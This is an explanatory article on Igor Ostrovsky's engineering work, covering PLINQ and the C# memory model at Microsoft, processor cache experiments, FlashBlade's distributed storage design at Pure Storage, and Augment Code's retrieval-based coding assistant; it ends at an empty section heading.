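# Igor Ostrovsky's work on parallel computing, data storage, AI coding tools and the tuned lens

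## Parallel queries in .NET at Microsoft

Igor Ostrovsky is a software engineer who has worked on programming tools for multicore computers, on data storage and on artificial intelligence. According to Augment Code, the AI coding company he later co-founded, he reached the 2007 World Finals of the ACM ICPC, a programming contest for university students, and spent six years at Microsoft. In December 2012 he was still there, as a senior software development engineer. He then became a chief architect at Pure Storage, where he led the technical development of FlashBlade, a system for storing files and objects on flash memory. He turned to generative AI in 2021 as engineer in residence at the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures. He and Guy Gur-Ari founded Augment Code in 2022, according to AI Engineer's *AI software development and agent orchestration*. In 2023 he co-authored the paper that introduced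 the tuned lens, a method for reading a language model's prediction at each of its layers. On 8 October 2026 the software delivery company Harness announced that it had acquired Augment Code. *Harness acquires Augment Code to bridge software engineering from idea to deployment* (Dotson, 2026) reported that the deal covered selected assets and that the team was to join Harness, and gave Ostrovsky's title as co-founder and chief technology officer.

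### More cores, but programs that used one

A core is one of several processing units on a chip, and each can run its own stream of instructions. A stream of instructions within a program is called a thread. A program with a single thread uses only one core at a time, even if the chip has many.

For a long time this hardly mattered, because each generation of chips ran the same program faster. Ostrovsky's team described the end of that period in Microsoft's *Welcome to the Parallel Extensions team blog!* (2007). The average PC's clock speed had grown more than tenfold between 1993 and 1999, but average processor speed had less than doubled in the four years before the post. Manufacturers were adding cores instead. The average PC on sale had two, and the team expected four within a year and eight two years later. If processors became a hundred times more powerful by adding cores, a program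 that still used one core would get at most 1 percent of the available computing power.

Programmers who created threads by hand had to divide the work themselves and keep the threads from corrupting each other's data. The team designed Parallel Extensions to handle most of this work in a library for .NET, Microsoft's platform for programs in C#, Visual Basic and other languages. One half, the Task Parallel Library, handled loops and separate tasks. In the team's example, a small change to the outer loop of a matrix multiplication made it run almost four times as fast on four cores, provided the matrices were large. Ostrovsky worked on the other half, Parallel Language Integrated Query (PLINQ). Microsoft released a first preview of both in November 2007 and included them in version 4 of the .NET Framework.

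### How a PLINQ query runs

PLINQ extends Language Integrated Query (LINQ), a notation for describing operations on a collection of data. The programmer states which items to keep and what to compute from each, and the library does the looping. Joe Duffy, who led development on the team, and Ed Essey, a program manager, introduced PLINQ to outside programmers in October 2007. A hand-written loop prescribes how to reach a result, argued Duffy and Essey, in *Parallel LINQ*, while a query prescribes only the result and so leaves room for a parallel method. A query over a list of orders might look like this:

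```
var costs = orders.AsParallel()
                  .Where(o => IsLate(o))
                  .Select(o => RefundCost(o));
```

Here `Where` keeps the orders that pass a test, and `Select` computes a value from each remaining order. Without `AsParallel`, this is an ordinary LINQ query that runs on one thread. `AsParallel` wraps the data source in a new type, which makes the compiler use PLINQ's versions of the operators that follow. As in LINQ, the work starts only when the program begins to read the results. Microsoft let programmers choose when to use `AsParallel` instead of making every LINQ query parallel, because a parallel run can return results in a different order, report errors differently and go wrong if the query changes shared data.

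Once the program reads from the query, PLINQ splits the input, which the team calls partitioning. Essey explained the methods in Microsoft's *Partitioning in PLINQ* (2009). The simplest suits arrays, whose length is known in advance. With 4 million elements and four cores, each core gets a block of 1 million. This works well if all elements take about the same time to process. If the slow ones sit together, one core ends up with most of the work while the others are idle. Ostrovsky (2009) showed how to switch an array to a method that balances the load in such cases, in the MSDN Magazine article *Data-Parallel Patterns and PLINQ*.

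Many sources, such as a stream of records from a file, have no known length in advance. Microsoft's *How PLINQ processes an IEnumerable on multiple cores* (2009) compares ways to divide such a source among threads. Copying everything into an array first takes memory and delays the start. Handing out elements one at a time avoids both problems, but a thread must then take a lock for every element, which makes the other threads wait. Chunks of 64 elements require fewer locks, but an input of 50 elements would go entirely to one thread. PLINQ therefore gives each thread a few chunks of one element, then a few of two, then a few of four, up to a limit. Short inputs still reach several cores, long inputs need few locks, and a thread that finishes early takes another chunk.

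Operators that match items with each other, such as `Join` and `GroupBy`, need the data to be split differently. PLINQ computes a hash, a number derived from each item's key, and sends items with the same hash to the same thread. Redistributing the items adds significant overhead, but each thread can then find all its matches independently.

The threads then run the operators. In simple queries, a thread tests one order and, if it is late, calculates the cost before starting on the next, so PLINQ does not have to store a complete list of late orders between the two steps.

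Whether and how a query merges its results depends on how the program uses them. An ordinary `foreach` loop reads results on its own thread while the workers continue in the background, and it waits whenever the next result is not ready. A call such as `ToArray` waits for the whole query and returns a finished array. With `ForAll`, the workers run an action supplied by the programmer on each result, so no merging is needed. The first design reserved one processor for the `foreach` loop, which left only one thread for the query on a dual-core machine. The team dropped this rule within weeks, as it explained in Microsoft's *PLINQ changes since the MSDN Magazine article*.

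Because threads finish at different times, results arrive in no fixed order. Doubling the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 can yield 0, 2, 4, 6 but also 6, 0, 2, 4. A programmer who needs the original order adds `AsOrdered`. According to Microsoft's *Introduction to PLINQ*, PLINQ still processes the items in parallel, then buffers and sorts the results. Duffy and Essey warned in 2007 that this could slow a query substantially. In 2009, when the software was close to release, Ostrovsky called the overhead typically modest, but neither article includes timings.

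PLINQ also has to collect errors. A sequential query stops at the first item that causes an exception, .NET's signal that an operation has failed. With several threads, several items can fail at nearly the same time. PLINQ tries to stop the remaining threads after the first failure, though some items may still go through the query. It gathers the exceptions into one object, an `AggregateException`, and passes it to the thread that started the query. It normally does this even for a single failure, so that the programmer has to write only one error handler.

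### Which work gains from it

Ostrovsky organized his 2009 article around patterns of computation in which each item needs little or nothing from the others. The simplest pattern applies a computationally intensive function to every item, and a similar one filters items with a computationally intensive test. Another is a search in which one input can produce any number of outputs. For example, to place queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, a program can prepare boards with a few queens already in place and let each thread find every solution that follows from its own boards.

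Reductions, which combine many items into one value, take more care because threads adding to the same running total would interfere with each other. When PLINQ computes an average, each thread keeps its own sum and count. After the threads finish, PLINQ combines these and divides the total sum by the total count. Ostrovsky used averaging to illustrate the mechanism but advised against using PLINQ for it, because two additions per item are too little work to justify the overhead.

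For example, suppose a query handles a million items and each takes 1 microsecond. One core needs 1 second and four cores need at best 0.25 seconds, so the parallel version can be faster only if splitting, scheduling and merging take less than 0.75 seconds in total. If each item takes only 10 nanoseconds, one core needs 10 milliseconds and four need at best 2.5, so an overhead of 7.5 milliseconds, or 7.5 nanoseconds per item, cancels the gain. Microsoft's *Speedup in PLINQ* makes the same argument with a thousand items of 1 millisecond each, and Microsoft's *Potential pitfalls with PLINQ* advises measuring a query before making it parallel.

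The share of the work that can run in parallel also limits the speedup. If that share is *p* and there are *n* cores, Amdahl's law puts the greatest possible speedup at 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*). When half of a program is parallel, four cores make it at most 1.6 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than twice as fast. Ostrovsky discussed this limit in *Most Common Performance Issues in Parallel Programs* (2008), an article for the team blog at Microsoft. He also pointed out that a program that spends 90 percent of its time waiting for a database has little to gain from more cores.

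Ostrovsky estimated that PLINQ sorted perhaps two to three times as fast as LINQ on a four-core machine. For an array of integers, however, .NET's ordinary `Array.Sort` was likely to be faster than either. It rearranges the array in place, whereas PLINQ has to leave the original intact and store a separate sorting key for each number.

Other queries are hard to split because of their logic. `TakeWhile` keeps items from the start of a sequence until one fails a test, so whether item 500 belongs in the result depends on the 499 before it. By default, PLINQ runs everything in such a query up to and including `TakeWhile` on one thread, according to the team's *PLINQ Queries That Run Sequentially* (Microsoft, 2009). This rule depends only on the combination of operators, not on how much computation the programmer's functions require, so a long calculation placed before `TakeWhile` can lose its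 parallelism without warning. Ostrovsky suggested either forcing parallel execution with a setting or inserting `AsSequential` after the slow step, so that PLINQ handles that step and ordinary LINQ handles the rest.

Shared data is the more serious danger because it produces wrong answers, not just slow ones. If a query increments a common counter for every item, two threads can read the same value and both write back that value plus one. Duffy and Essey noted that making each increment indivisible corrects the count, but the threads then spend their time waiting for one another. They advised programmers to keep shared, changeable data out of queries.

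### Ostrovsky's share and the team's

Microsoft described Ostrovsky as the main implementer of PLINQ and Duffy as its originator. The author's note to the 2009 article calls Ostrovsky "the primary developer for PLINQ". In March 2008 he and Duffy explained how PLINQ works internally in an interview for Channel 9, Microsoft's video site for developers. *New PLINQ video on Channel 9* (2008), Microsoft's announcement of the interview, credits Duffy with the original PLINQ paper, which Bill Gates read, and says that Ostrovsky "spends his time implementing PLINQ and associated technologies".

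Others had already published much of the design by then. Duffy and Essey's article described `AsParallel`, the different ways of reading results, optional ordering and the combined exception. It is harder to tell who designed the partitioning methods. Essey wrote the overview, and the post on growing chunks refers to "our solution", so it is safest to credit the team.

Ostrovsky's authorship of the 2008 article on performance is clearer, because he wrote on his blog, in *most common performance issues in parallel programs*, that he had put it together for the team. One of its topics was the effect of processor caches. He returned to this subject in a later post, which his colleague Toub (2010) recommended to the team's readers in *Gallery of Processor Cache Effects*. PLINQ is still part of .NET, and Microsoft's current reference documentation describes the type its queries are based on in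 *ParallelQuery Class*.

### The C# memory model

PLINQ mostly spares programmers from working with threads directly. Ostrovsky's last major articles at Microsoft dealt with what happens when programmers work without such help. Toub (2012) announced them in *C# memory model articles* and described Ostrovsky as "one of the minds behind the parallel programming support in the .NET Framework".

A memory model is the set of rules for what one thread may see of another thread's reads and writes. Compilers and processors rearrange these operations for speed, explained Ostrovsky (2012), in *The C# Memory Model in Theory and Practice*, and they may do so as long as a program with one thread would behave the same. A second thread can notice the difference. In his example `_data` starts at 0 and `_initialized` at false:

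```
// Thread 1               // Thread 2
_data = 42;               if (_initialized)
_initialized = true;          Console.WriteLine(_data);
```

The second thread can unexpectedly print 0, rather than 42 or nothing. If the two writes change places, thread 2 may see `_initialized` as true before `_data` holds 42. If the reads change places instead, thread 2 can read the old `_data` before thread 1 performs both writes, then find `_initialized` true and print the old value.

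Declaring `_initialized` as `volatile` prevents both cases, because earlier operations cannot move past a volatile write and later operations cannot move ahead of a volatile read. Declaring `_data` as `volatile` instead would not help. For most programs, Ostrovsky recommended locks. If every thread uses the same lock, only one thread at a time can run the code it protects, and the reordering is harmless.

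Such mistakes are hard to find by testing. The x86 and x64 processors in ordinary PCs reorder operations only in narrow circumstances, so a faulty program may work there and fail on other hardware. Ostrovsky advised relying only on the guarantees in the published C# standard, and covered the behavior of particular processors in the second part of the article. The .NET runtime project has since moved toward stronger guarantees. Its document *Memory model* describes the very weak model in the related ECMA-335 standard as having little practical benefit, and sets out rules that current runtimes follow and that the project expects to keep.

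## Measuring how processor caches affect programs

The C# memory model determines which values a thread may read, but how long a read takes depends largely on the processor's caches. *Gallery of Processor Cache Effects*, a post from early 2010 on Ostrovsky's blog igoro.com, measures the caches' effects with seven short C# examples. Toub recommended the post on 8 February 2010 and pointed out that caches affect serial programs as well as parallel ones. A week later, the C++ specialist Herb Sutter (2010) wrote in *igor ostrovsky and the seven cache effects* that every advanced developer should know these effects. He had covered four of them himself in a talk and in articles.

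Main memory holds each bit as a tiny electric charge. To read a bit, the memory chip copies the charge into a buffer that amplifies it, then sends the value to the processor. A core could execute hundreds of instructions in that time. A cache is a smaller, faster memory close to the core that keeps copies of recently used data. A cache needs four to six transistors per bit, while main memory generally needs one, so fast caches are small and processors have several levels of them. On Ostrovsky's quad-core machine, each core had a level 1 (L1) data cache of 32 kB, and each pair of cores shared a level 2 (L2) cache of 4 MB. (Here 1 kB is 1,024 bytes and 1 MB is 1,024 kB.) Many processors also have a third level.

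### Cache lines

The post opens with two loops over the same array. They differ only in `step`, which is 1 in the first loop and 16 in the second:

```
int[] data = new int[67108864];

for (int k = 0; k < data.Length; k += step)
    data[k] = data[k] * 3;
```

The first loop multiplied all 67 million integers by 3 and took 80 milliseconds. The second multiplied only every sixteenth integer and took 78 milliseconds.

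The times are so close because a processor fetches data from main memory in whole cache lines rather than single integers. A line is typically 64 bytes and holds 16 integers of 4 bytes each, so both loops load every line of the array. On Ostrovsky's machine, this loading took longer than the arithmetic. He then tried other steps and found that the time hardly changed for steps up to 16. Each doubling of the step beyond that halved the time, since a loop with a step of 32 uses only every other line.

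The order in which a program accesses its data matters for the same reason. *False Sharing*, a column by Toub, Ostrovsky and Yildiz in the October 2008 issue of MSDN Magazine, compares filling a table of 10,000 by 10,000 integers row by row and column by column. Going row by row was almost twice as fast. .NET stores each row as one continuous block, so neighbors in a row usually share a cache line, while neighbors in a column are 40,000 bytes apart. The 10,000 cache lines that one column touches add up to about 640 kB and fit in the laptop's 2 MB L2 cache, which may be why going column by column wasn't even slower.

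How closely the two loops match in running time depends on how fast a machine's processor is relative to its memory. A reader's laptop took 908 milliseconds at step 1, 417 at step 2, about 390 from step 4 to step 16, 217 at step 32 and 106 at step 64. The processor does arithmetic while data loads from memory, so the slower of the two determines the total time. This was the arithmetic at step 1 and the loading from step 4 onward.

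The 908-millisecond loop ran first, on a new array, so part of its time may have gone to the operating system supplying memory, which often happens only when a program first touches it. Another reader, using C++ on a MacBook Pro, filled the array before starting the timer and saw much the same pattern. The loop took 188, 96 and 50 milliseconds for steps 1, 2 and 4, and 29 for step 16. Beyond step 16, the time barely fell. Some processors fetch cache lines in pairs, which would explain this, but the reader did not investigate.

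How a test is run can matter as much as the processor. A reader with an Intel Atom, a low-power chip, measured about 1,500, 1,000 and 400 milliseconds for steps 1, 2 and 16. Ostrovsky asked whether this was an optimized build running without a debugger. The reader had used a testing framework, and the same code took 540, 462 and 456 milliseconds as an optimized, standalone program, much closer to the flat result in Ostrovsky's post.

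### Cache sizes and overlapping instructions

The third example shows the sizes of the L1 and L2 caches. A loop performs 67 million increments whatever the size of the array, moving to the next cache line each time and returning to the start of the array when it reaches the end. Ostrovsky's program slowed down noticeably when the array grew beyond 32 kB and no longer fit in L1, and again when it grew beyond 4 MB and no longer fit in L2.

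Those two sizes are specific to his machine, but the steps appear on others. A reader with an Intel Xeon W3520 measured 1.1, 1.5 and 2.1 nanoseconds per access for its three cache levels and 5.5 nanoseconds for main memory, which is low. Another reader pointed out that the loop moves through the array in regular steps, so the processor can predict which lines come next and load them in advance. To measure the full delay, a program has to access addresses in an order the processor cannot predict.

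The fourth example is about work that a single core can do at the same time. It compares a loop that increments `a[0]` twice in each round with one that increments `a[0]` and `a[1]` once each.

Both loops perform the same number of increments, but the second was about twice as fast on every machine Ostrovsky tried. In the first loop, each increment has to wait for the result of the one before. In the second, the increments of `a[0]` and `a[1]` are independent, so the core can overlap them. Ostrovsky had checked the machine code, which ruled out readers' suspicion that the compiler had merged the first pair into a single addition of 2.

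To continue such a chain, the core must read back a value it has just written. *Load-store conflicts* (2025) explains how this works on current processors. A write first enters a queue called the store buffer, and a later read of the same address can take the value from there without waiting for the cache. In the article's example, a program that decodes 3D models on an AMD Ryzen 7950X needed about 8.7 clock cycles per triangle when built with one version of a compiler, and 13.6 with the next. The newer version wrote two 32-bit numbers separately but read them back as one 64-bit value, which that processor cannot assemble from its store buffer. The exact factor of two in Ostrovsky's test therefore depends on the processor, but chains of dependent reads and writes still limit programs.

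### Associativity

A cache also needs a rule for where to put each line. If a line could go anywhere, the processor would have to check every slot whenever it looked for data. If each line had only one possible slot, two lines assigned to the same slot would keep replacing each other. Most processors use a compromise called set associativity, which divides the cache into sets and lets a line occupy any slot within one particular set.

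Ostrovsky's L2 cache was 16-way associative, which means that each set had 16 slots. Its layout follows from its size:

- 4,194,304 bytes / 64 bytes per line = 65,536 slots
- 65,536 slots / 16 slots per set = 4,096 sets

Consecutive 64-byte lines go to consecutive sets, wrapping back to set 0 after set 4,095. Addresses 262,144 bytes (4,096 × 64) apart therefore fall in the same set and compete for its 16 slots.

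The test program increments every *K*-th byte of an array, returns to the start when it reaches the end, and stops after 1,048,576 increments. With *K* = 512 and an 8 MB array, each pass touches 8,388,608 / 512 = 16,384 bytes, all on different cache lines. Because 512 bytes is eight lines, the loop uses only every eighth set, or 512 of the 4,096. Each of those sets has 16 slots for 16,384 / 512 = 32 lines. If a set always discards the line that has gone unused longest, every line will be gone before the loop comes back to it.

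The 16,384 lines take up only 1 MB, a quarter of the cache, but they can't go in the other 3,584 sets. A slightly longer step of 576 bytes, or nine lines, would avoid the problem, because the loop would reach every set and none would have to hold more than four lines. Halving the array to 4 MB would also work, because a 512-byte step would then touch 8,192 lines, exactly 16 for each set it uses, and they would just fit.

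Ostrovsky ran the program for many steps and array sizes and plotted the times as colors. The slow runs took about 80 milliseconds and the fast ones about 10, or roughly 76 and 10 nanoseconds per increment. Steps such as 256 and 512 appear as vertical stripes of slow runs that end at an array size of 4 MB. The chart also has a triangle of slow runs for small steps and large arrays, caused by the cache's total size rather than its division into sets. For example, a step of 128 bytes through a 16 MB array uses 8 MB of lines, which would not fit in a 4 MB cache of any design.

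This calculation is based on the addresses that the program uses, but caches often use physical addresses, according to lecture slides from the University of Virginia. The operating system divides memory into pages, usually of 4 kB, and can place each page anywhere in physical memory. Only the lowest 12 bits of an address, which give the position within the page, are sure to be the same in the program's address and the physical one. This makes no difference for an L1 cache like Ostrovsky's, because the six bits that select one of its 64 sets are all among those 12, as the article *Cache* shows for an Intel processor. The L2 cache needs 12 bits to select a set, and six of them depend on where the operating system has placed the page.

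The 8 MB result holds despite this complication. A loop with a 512-byte step touches the same eight positions in every page, so it can reach at most 512 sets wherever the pages are. Those sets have 8,192 slots, too few for the loop's 16,384 lines.

The boundary at 4 MB is less certain. The array fills 1,024 pages, and the six remaining bits divide these into 64 groups, each with its own sets. The whole array fits in the cache only if each group has exactly 16 pages. With random placement, some groups would have more and would keep losing lines while others had unused slots. Windows uses page coloring to spread pages across the groups, which is probably why the stripes in Ostrovsky's chart end so cleanly.

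This result depends more on the hardware than the others do. According to the same slides, some L3 caches choose the set with a hash of the address, so simple division does not predict which steps will be slow. Ostrovsky did not think programmers should worry much about associativity.

### False sharing

The sixth example returns to several cores. Each of four threads runs a loop like this one, with its own position in a shared array of integers:

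```
for (int n = 0; n < 100_000_000; n++)
    counters[position] += 3;
```

The threads took 4.3 seconds to finish with positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, but about one fifteenth of that time, 0.28 seconds, with positions 16, 32, 48 and 64.

No thread uses another's counter, but in the slow case all four counters were very likely on one cache line. When a core changes a value, the hardware marks the whole line containing it as invalid in the other cores' caches. Each update therefore forces the other three cores to fetch the line again, although their own counters have not changed. Programmers call this false sharing. In the fast case the counters were 64 bytes apart, so each had its own line.

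Ostrovsky did not explain why the fast case starts at position 16 rather than 0. Duffy's *false sharing is no fun* (2009) gives a likely reason. The .NET runtime stores an array's length just before its first element and reads that length to check each access. A thread that kept changing element 0 could therefore slow down every other thread using the array.

The 2008 column shows that the PLINQ team had run into the problem in its own code. Each worker thread in a query constantly updates its own object, which tracks the thread's place in the input. If one thread creates all these objects in a row, they are likely to end up close together in memory. Toub and colleagues reproduced the effect with random number generators, one for each thread. Moving the generators apart made the program up to six times faster on a dual-core machine.

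Toub and colleagues also counted how often the L2 cache had to load a line, which is more direct evidence than running times. Four threads repeatedly updated an array of about 100 kB, small enough to stay in the cache. The cache loaded lines 310 million times when the threads' accesses were 4 bytes apart, 95 million times when they were 16 bytes apart and 240,000 times when they were well separated.

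*false sharing false*, a reply to the column and to Ostrovsky's 2008 article on performance, objected that programmers should eliminate all sharing, because the hardware handles false and true sharing the same way. This is right about the hardware, since four threads that update one common counter also keep invalidating each other's copies. But moving data apart solves only false sharing. A common counter requires a different method, such as the separate sums that PLINQ keeps when it computes an average.

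*Fast Concurrent Primitives Despite Contention* (2026) confirmed that updates to shared memory are slow, using a 72-core server on which every thread accessed the same four memory locations, each on its own cache line. When the threads only read, throughput grew almost in proportion to their number. When they also wrote, the running time grew in proportion to the number of threads, so adding threads barely increased the number of updates per second. This was true sharing, but as with false sharing, the slowdown occurs because a write by one core invalidates other cores' copies of the line.

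The newest figures on false sharing come from an informal test from May 2026, *Spent an afternoon on a perf issue that 56 bytes of padding fixed*. Two threads on an AMD Zen 4 processor incremented separate counters 50 million times each. They took 924 milliseconds with both counters on the same cache line and 184 milliseconds with 56 unused bytes between them. This fivefold difference is not directly comparable with Ostrovsky's fifteenfold one, because the test used two threads instead of four, and atomic increments, which are slower than ordinary ones.

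Simple demonstrations can also fail. Ostrovsky had to adjust his example because his home machine avoided some of the invalidations in the simplest cases. The 2026 server also interfered with simple tests by combining a thread's repeated writes to a single location, so the test used four locations.

The spacing needed to keep data on separate cache lines also varies by processor. The current .NET source file *Padding.cs* allows 64 bytes for a line on most processors but 128 on ARM64, the type of processor in recent Macs and most phones. On a machine with 128-byte lines, Ostrovsky's spacing of 64 bytes could leave two counters on the same line.

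Such padding uses memory, and the Linux kernel documentation's *False Sharing* advises developers to weigh this extra memory use, even though harmful cases become more frequent as core counts rise. False sharing can also slow threads that only read data. In an example from the kernel documentation, one core keeps updating a counter stored beside a name, so other cores that only read the name have to reload the cache line repeatedly, although the name never changes.

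### The result he could not explain

For the last example, Ostrovsky declared seven integer variables, A to G, and incremented some of them in a loop that ran 200 million times on one thread.

| Variables incremented | Increments per round | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 2 | 518 ms |
| A, C, E and G | 4 | 448 ms |
| A, B, C and D | 4 | 719 ms |

Ostrovsky found that certain sets of four increments took less time than two. He suspected that the cause was the way some L1 caches divide their storage into banks, which can serve two accesses at once only if the accesses fall in different banks. He said he did not know the cause and asked readers for an explanation.

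Several readers suggested that the compiler had combined the increments into one instruction that handled four numbers. Ostrovsky replied that .NET's compiler did not do this, and that the machine code for the two sets of four differed only in the addresses. One reader reproduced the gap between those sets in C++, so a quirk of C# is an unlikely cause, while another reader's processor did not show the odd behavior. The reader who had used C++ asked an Intel engineer, who thought the behavior had to do with how the processor assigns instructions to its circuits and how quickly it detects that a read needs a value still waiting to be written. Finding out more would require a detailed simulation, since even the processors' designers could not work out such cases on paper.

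## From FlashBlade to Augment Code and Harness

At Microsoft, Ostrovsky had worked on dividing a task among the cores of one computer. In 2013 he joined Pure Storage, where he helped design a system that divides data among many small computers and keeps it available when one fails.

Pure Storage already sold FlashArray, which used flash memory instead of spinning disks for companies' most important applications. But according to the company's *Introducing FlashBlade*, most organizations kept large collections of files on big, slow disks and analyzed them in batches. Pure Storage thought flash could make this work much faster at a similar cost. It asked its co-founder John Hayes to recruit a separate team, which was free to reuse FlashArray's software or start again. After three years of development, Pure Storage introduced the team's product, FlashBlade.

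### Blades and flash

A blade is a circuit board that slides into a shared chassis. Each first-generation blade carried 8 or 52 terabytes of flash, an Intel processor, ordinary memory and some NVRAM, which is fast memory that keeps its contents when the power fails. Adding a blade therefore increases both processing power and storage space. An Ethernet network inside the chassis connects the blades, and each blade's processor can reach the flash on all the others.

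A flash chip has to erase a whole block before it can write there again, and each block wears out after a limited number of erasures. An ordinary solid-state drive has its own software to manage this. Pure Storage instead put raw flash chips in the blades and wrote software, called Elasticity, that manages flash across the whole system. Elasticity also stores the data as objects and lets other computers access it through standard file and object protocols.

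In beta tests, Pure Storage measured up to 15 gigabytes per second from one chassis. It gave the usable capacity as 1.6 petabytes, assuming the software could shrink the data to a third of its size. Without that reduction, the chassis would hold about 0.53 petabytes.

### How the system protects and finds data

Two patents that Pure Storage filed in June 2014, both naming Ostrovsky as an inventor, give more detail. They describe a chassis of "storage nodes", which can be blades. They list several options for most steps, so they explain the design but don't show which options Pure Storage shipped. Their main points match the product, though. The launch release, which the company now publishes under its new name, Everpure, also describes NVRAM that protects unfinished writes and a code that adds two redundant pieces to the data.

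The simplest way to survive the loss of any two blades is to keep three copies of everything, which triples the flash needed. Erasure coding needs much less. Suppose two blades store the numbers 5 and 9, a third stores their sum, 14, and a fourth stores 5 + 2 × 9 = 23. Any two of these four numbers determine the original pair. If the first two blades fail, 23 − 14 gives 9, and 14 − 9 gives 5.

FlashBlade's designers applied the same principle to larger groups. In an example from *Rebuilding data across storage nodes* (Hayes, Colgrove and colleagues, 2015), the system cuts a segment of data into ten pieces, or shards, and computes two more. It stores each of the twelve on a different node, and any ten can restore the segment. Ten terabytes of data then take up 12 terabytes of flash, compared with 30 for three copies.

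Smaller errors can occur inside a single flash chip, so the system stores a checksum, a short number computed from the data, with each block of about a kilobyte. The checksum also covers the block's logical address, so the check fails even if intact data is in the wrong place. When a check fails, the system can treat the block as lost and rebuild it from the other shards.

The system also needs a way to find the blade in charge of a file. In the patent, every file, directory and segment belongs to a group called an authority, and only one node at a time may change the contents of that group. To find that node, the system uses a hash or similar calculation to turn the file's number into the number of an authority, then maps the authority to the node that currently owns it. PLINQ used hashes in a similar way to send matching items to the same thread.

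The set of authorities never changes, so the first step always has the same result, but an authority's owner can change. If 1,000 authorities are spread evenly over ten blades and one blade fails, 100 need new owners and the other 900 can stay where they are. Every node can do the calculation itself, which avoids a central directory that could become overloaded or fail. The owner does not have to store the data, since the shards are on many blades, so moving an authority to another blade transfers responsibility for the files without copying their contents.

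When new data arrives, the owner splits it into shards and sends them out. Urgent writes can go to NVRAM on several nodes first and to flash later. In the patents, this NVRAM can be ordinary memory with a capacitor or battery that powers it just long enough to copy its contents to flash.

Some changes involve two owners, such as moving a file between directories that belong to different authorities. A crash halfway through could leave the file in both places or in neither. Hayes, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2015), in *Mechanism for persisting messages in a storage system*, describe a way to prevent this. The first owner records the request on several nodes and passes it to the second owner only when enough copies exist. If the first node then fails, the others still have a record of what remains to be done.

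### When a blade fails

Each node regularly sends the others a short message called a heartbeat. If a node's heartbeats stop or it no longer answers queries, the others can mark it unreachable and assign its authorities to new owners.

However, a node that is only slow or briefly disconnected can appear to have failed. If it kept working after another node had taken over, both could change the same file. Hayes and colleagues therefore suggest a consensus protocol such as Paxos, in which a new owner takes over only after a majority of the nodes agree.

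The system then restores the missing shards. In a chassis with 14 blades and segments of twelve shards, one blade failure leaves each affected segment with eleven shards, so it could survive only one more loss. The system reads ten of them, computes the missing one and writes it to a blade that does not yet hold a shard of that segment. After this, the data can again survive two losses. After a third blade failure, only eleven blades would remain, too few for twelve shards on separate blades, so the system would have to switch to a smaller layout, such as nine data shards and two redundant ones.

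This rebuilding starts without waiting for anyone to request the data. Otherwise, a file that nobody opened for a year could spend that year with less protection. As a safeguard against overreaction, the system stops moving data if too many nodes fail within a short time and waits for an administrator to step in.

Later versions kept the basic design. Futurum Group, a research firm, describes a FlashBlade system with up to 100 blades in ten chassis that still distributes redundant shards across blades.

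### Ostrovsky's role at Pure Storage

Scott Dietzen, a former chief executive of Pure Storage, called Ostrovsky the chief architect of FlashBlade in *Rethinking Software Development with AI*, a What the futr podcast interview. In a biography, Pure Storage gives his title as technical director and chief architect on FlashBlade and says he was on the engineering team from 2013, when the product was still an idea. Augment Code says on its team page that he led FlashBlade's technical development "to $2B lifetime sales".

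Others had a large part in the design. Hayes started the team and is the first inventor on both patents. Robert Lee, also named on both, was later vice president and chief architect at Pure Storage, according to Lee and Tsai's *AI to be new direction for storage industry*. Everpure credits Joshua Robinson, a founding engineer, with core components for metadata and for reading and writing data. The patent on rebuilding has five inventors and the one on messages has seven, and it is unclear who contributed which idea. A later patent, Hayes, Colgrove and colleagues' *Automatically reconfiguring a storage memory topology* (2018), names Ostrovsky and five others.

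### The founding of Augment Code

Before he founded Augment Code, Ostrovsky spent more than a year "reinventing himself around AI technology", as Dietzen recalled on the podcast. His co-founder, Gur-Ari, had trained as a theoretical physicist, led a research team at Google and contributed to its PaLM language models. Sutter Hill Ventures, where Ostrovsky had become engineer in residence in 2021, led Augment Code's first funding round, of $25 million, according to Dietzen (2024) in *Augment Code raises $227 Million to empower software teams with AI*. A Sutter Hill managing director called the company the firm's first big bet on AI.

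Dirk Meister, a founding engineer who had also worked at Pure Storage, got a call from a former colleague about a new company doing "AI for Code". He remembers four people in a small room, when the idea still needed explaining. ChatGPT came out a few months after he joined.

The company worked in secret until April 2024, when it announced a $227 million funding round that valued it at $977 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Secretive AI coding assistant startup Augment raises $227M to rival GitHub's Copilot* (2024). Dietzen was chief executive by then. The Letter Two's *Augment Code Unveils AI-Powered Coding Tool to Challenge GitHub Copilot's Dominance* (2024) covered the product launch that October.

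### Finding the relevant code

Augment Code's founders wanted to help engineers who maintain very large programs. Dietzen contrasted big open-source projects of about 20 million lines with company codebases of 200 million, which no single engineer understands as a whole. A language model cannot simply read all of this code for each question. At ten tokens a line, 200 million lines would come to 2 billion tokens. A standard language model also compares each token with all the earlier ones, so ten times as much text requires about a hundred times as many comparisons.

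The alternative is to find the few passages that matter and give the model only those. This is known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and it usually works as follows:

1. The system divides the code into short passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, such that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. These lists form the index.
2. When a developer asks a question or starts typing, the system converts that text into a list of numbers too and looks for the closest matches in the index.
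3. The system puts the matching passages into the language model's input, together with the developer's request.

For example, a developer might ask where a program calculates refunds for late orders. The function could be called `CompensationDue` and never use the word "refund". A search for "refund" would miss it, but an embedding model may still place the question and the function close together. If the search fails, the language model has to answer without seeing the function and may write a second version of it. Dietzen said that tools without knowledge of the existing software tend to duplicate code in this way, while Augment Code's product could point out code to reuse or delete.

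Meister, who worked on indexing, retrieval and running the models, explained why this was hard to do at scale. The largest customers had tens of thousands of engineers and 100,000 or more files, and the files kept changing. If the index is an hour old, the model can call a function by a name that a developer has just changed. The system therefore had to process thousands of files per second and still update each developer's personal index quickly. Developers would accept a good code completion after 300 milliseconds, but after 700 they had already continued typing. The team wrote its own software to run the embedding models because general cloud services did not use the graphics processors efficiently enough.

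Another option would be fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a customer's code. The model would then need retraining whenever the code changed, whereas an index only needs an update. Gur-Ari discussed the choice in an AI Native Dev podcast titled *RAG beats Fine-Tuning in learning your code base*. Augment Code did fine-tune open models to make its early ones, but fine-tuning can improve a model's general coding ability without teaching it any particular customer's codebase. Some later products relied on other companies' models. Cerebral Valley reported that the code review tool used OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

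### How much it helps

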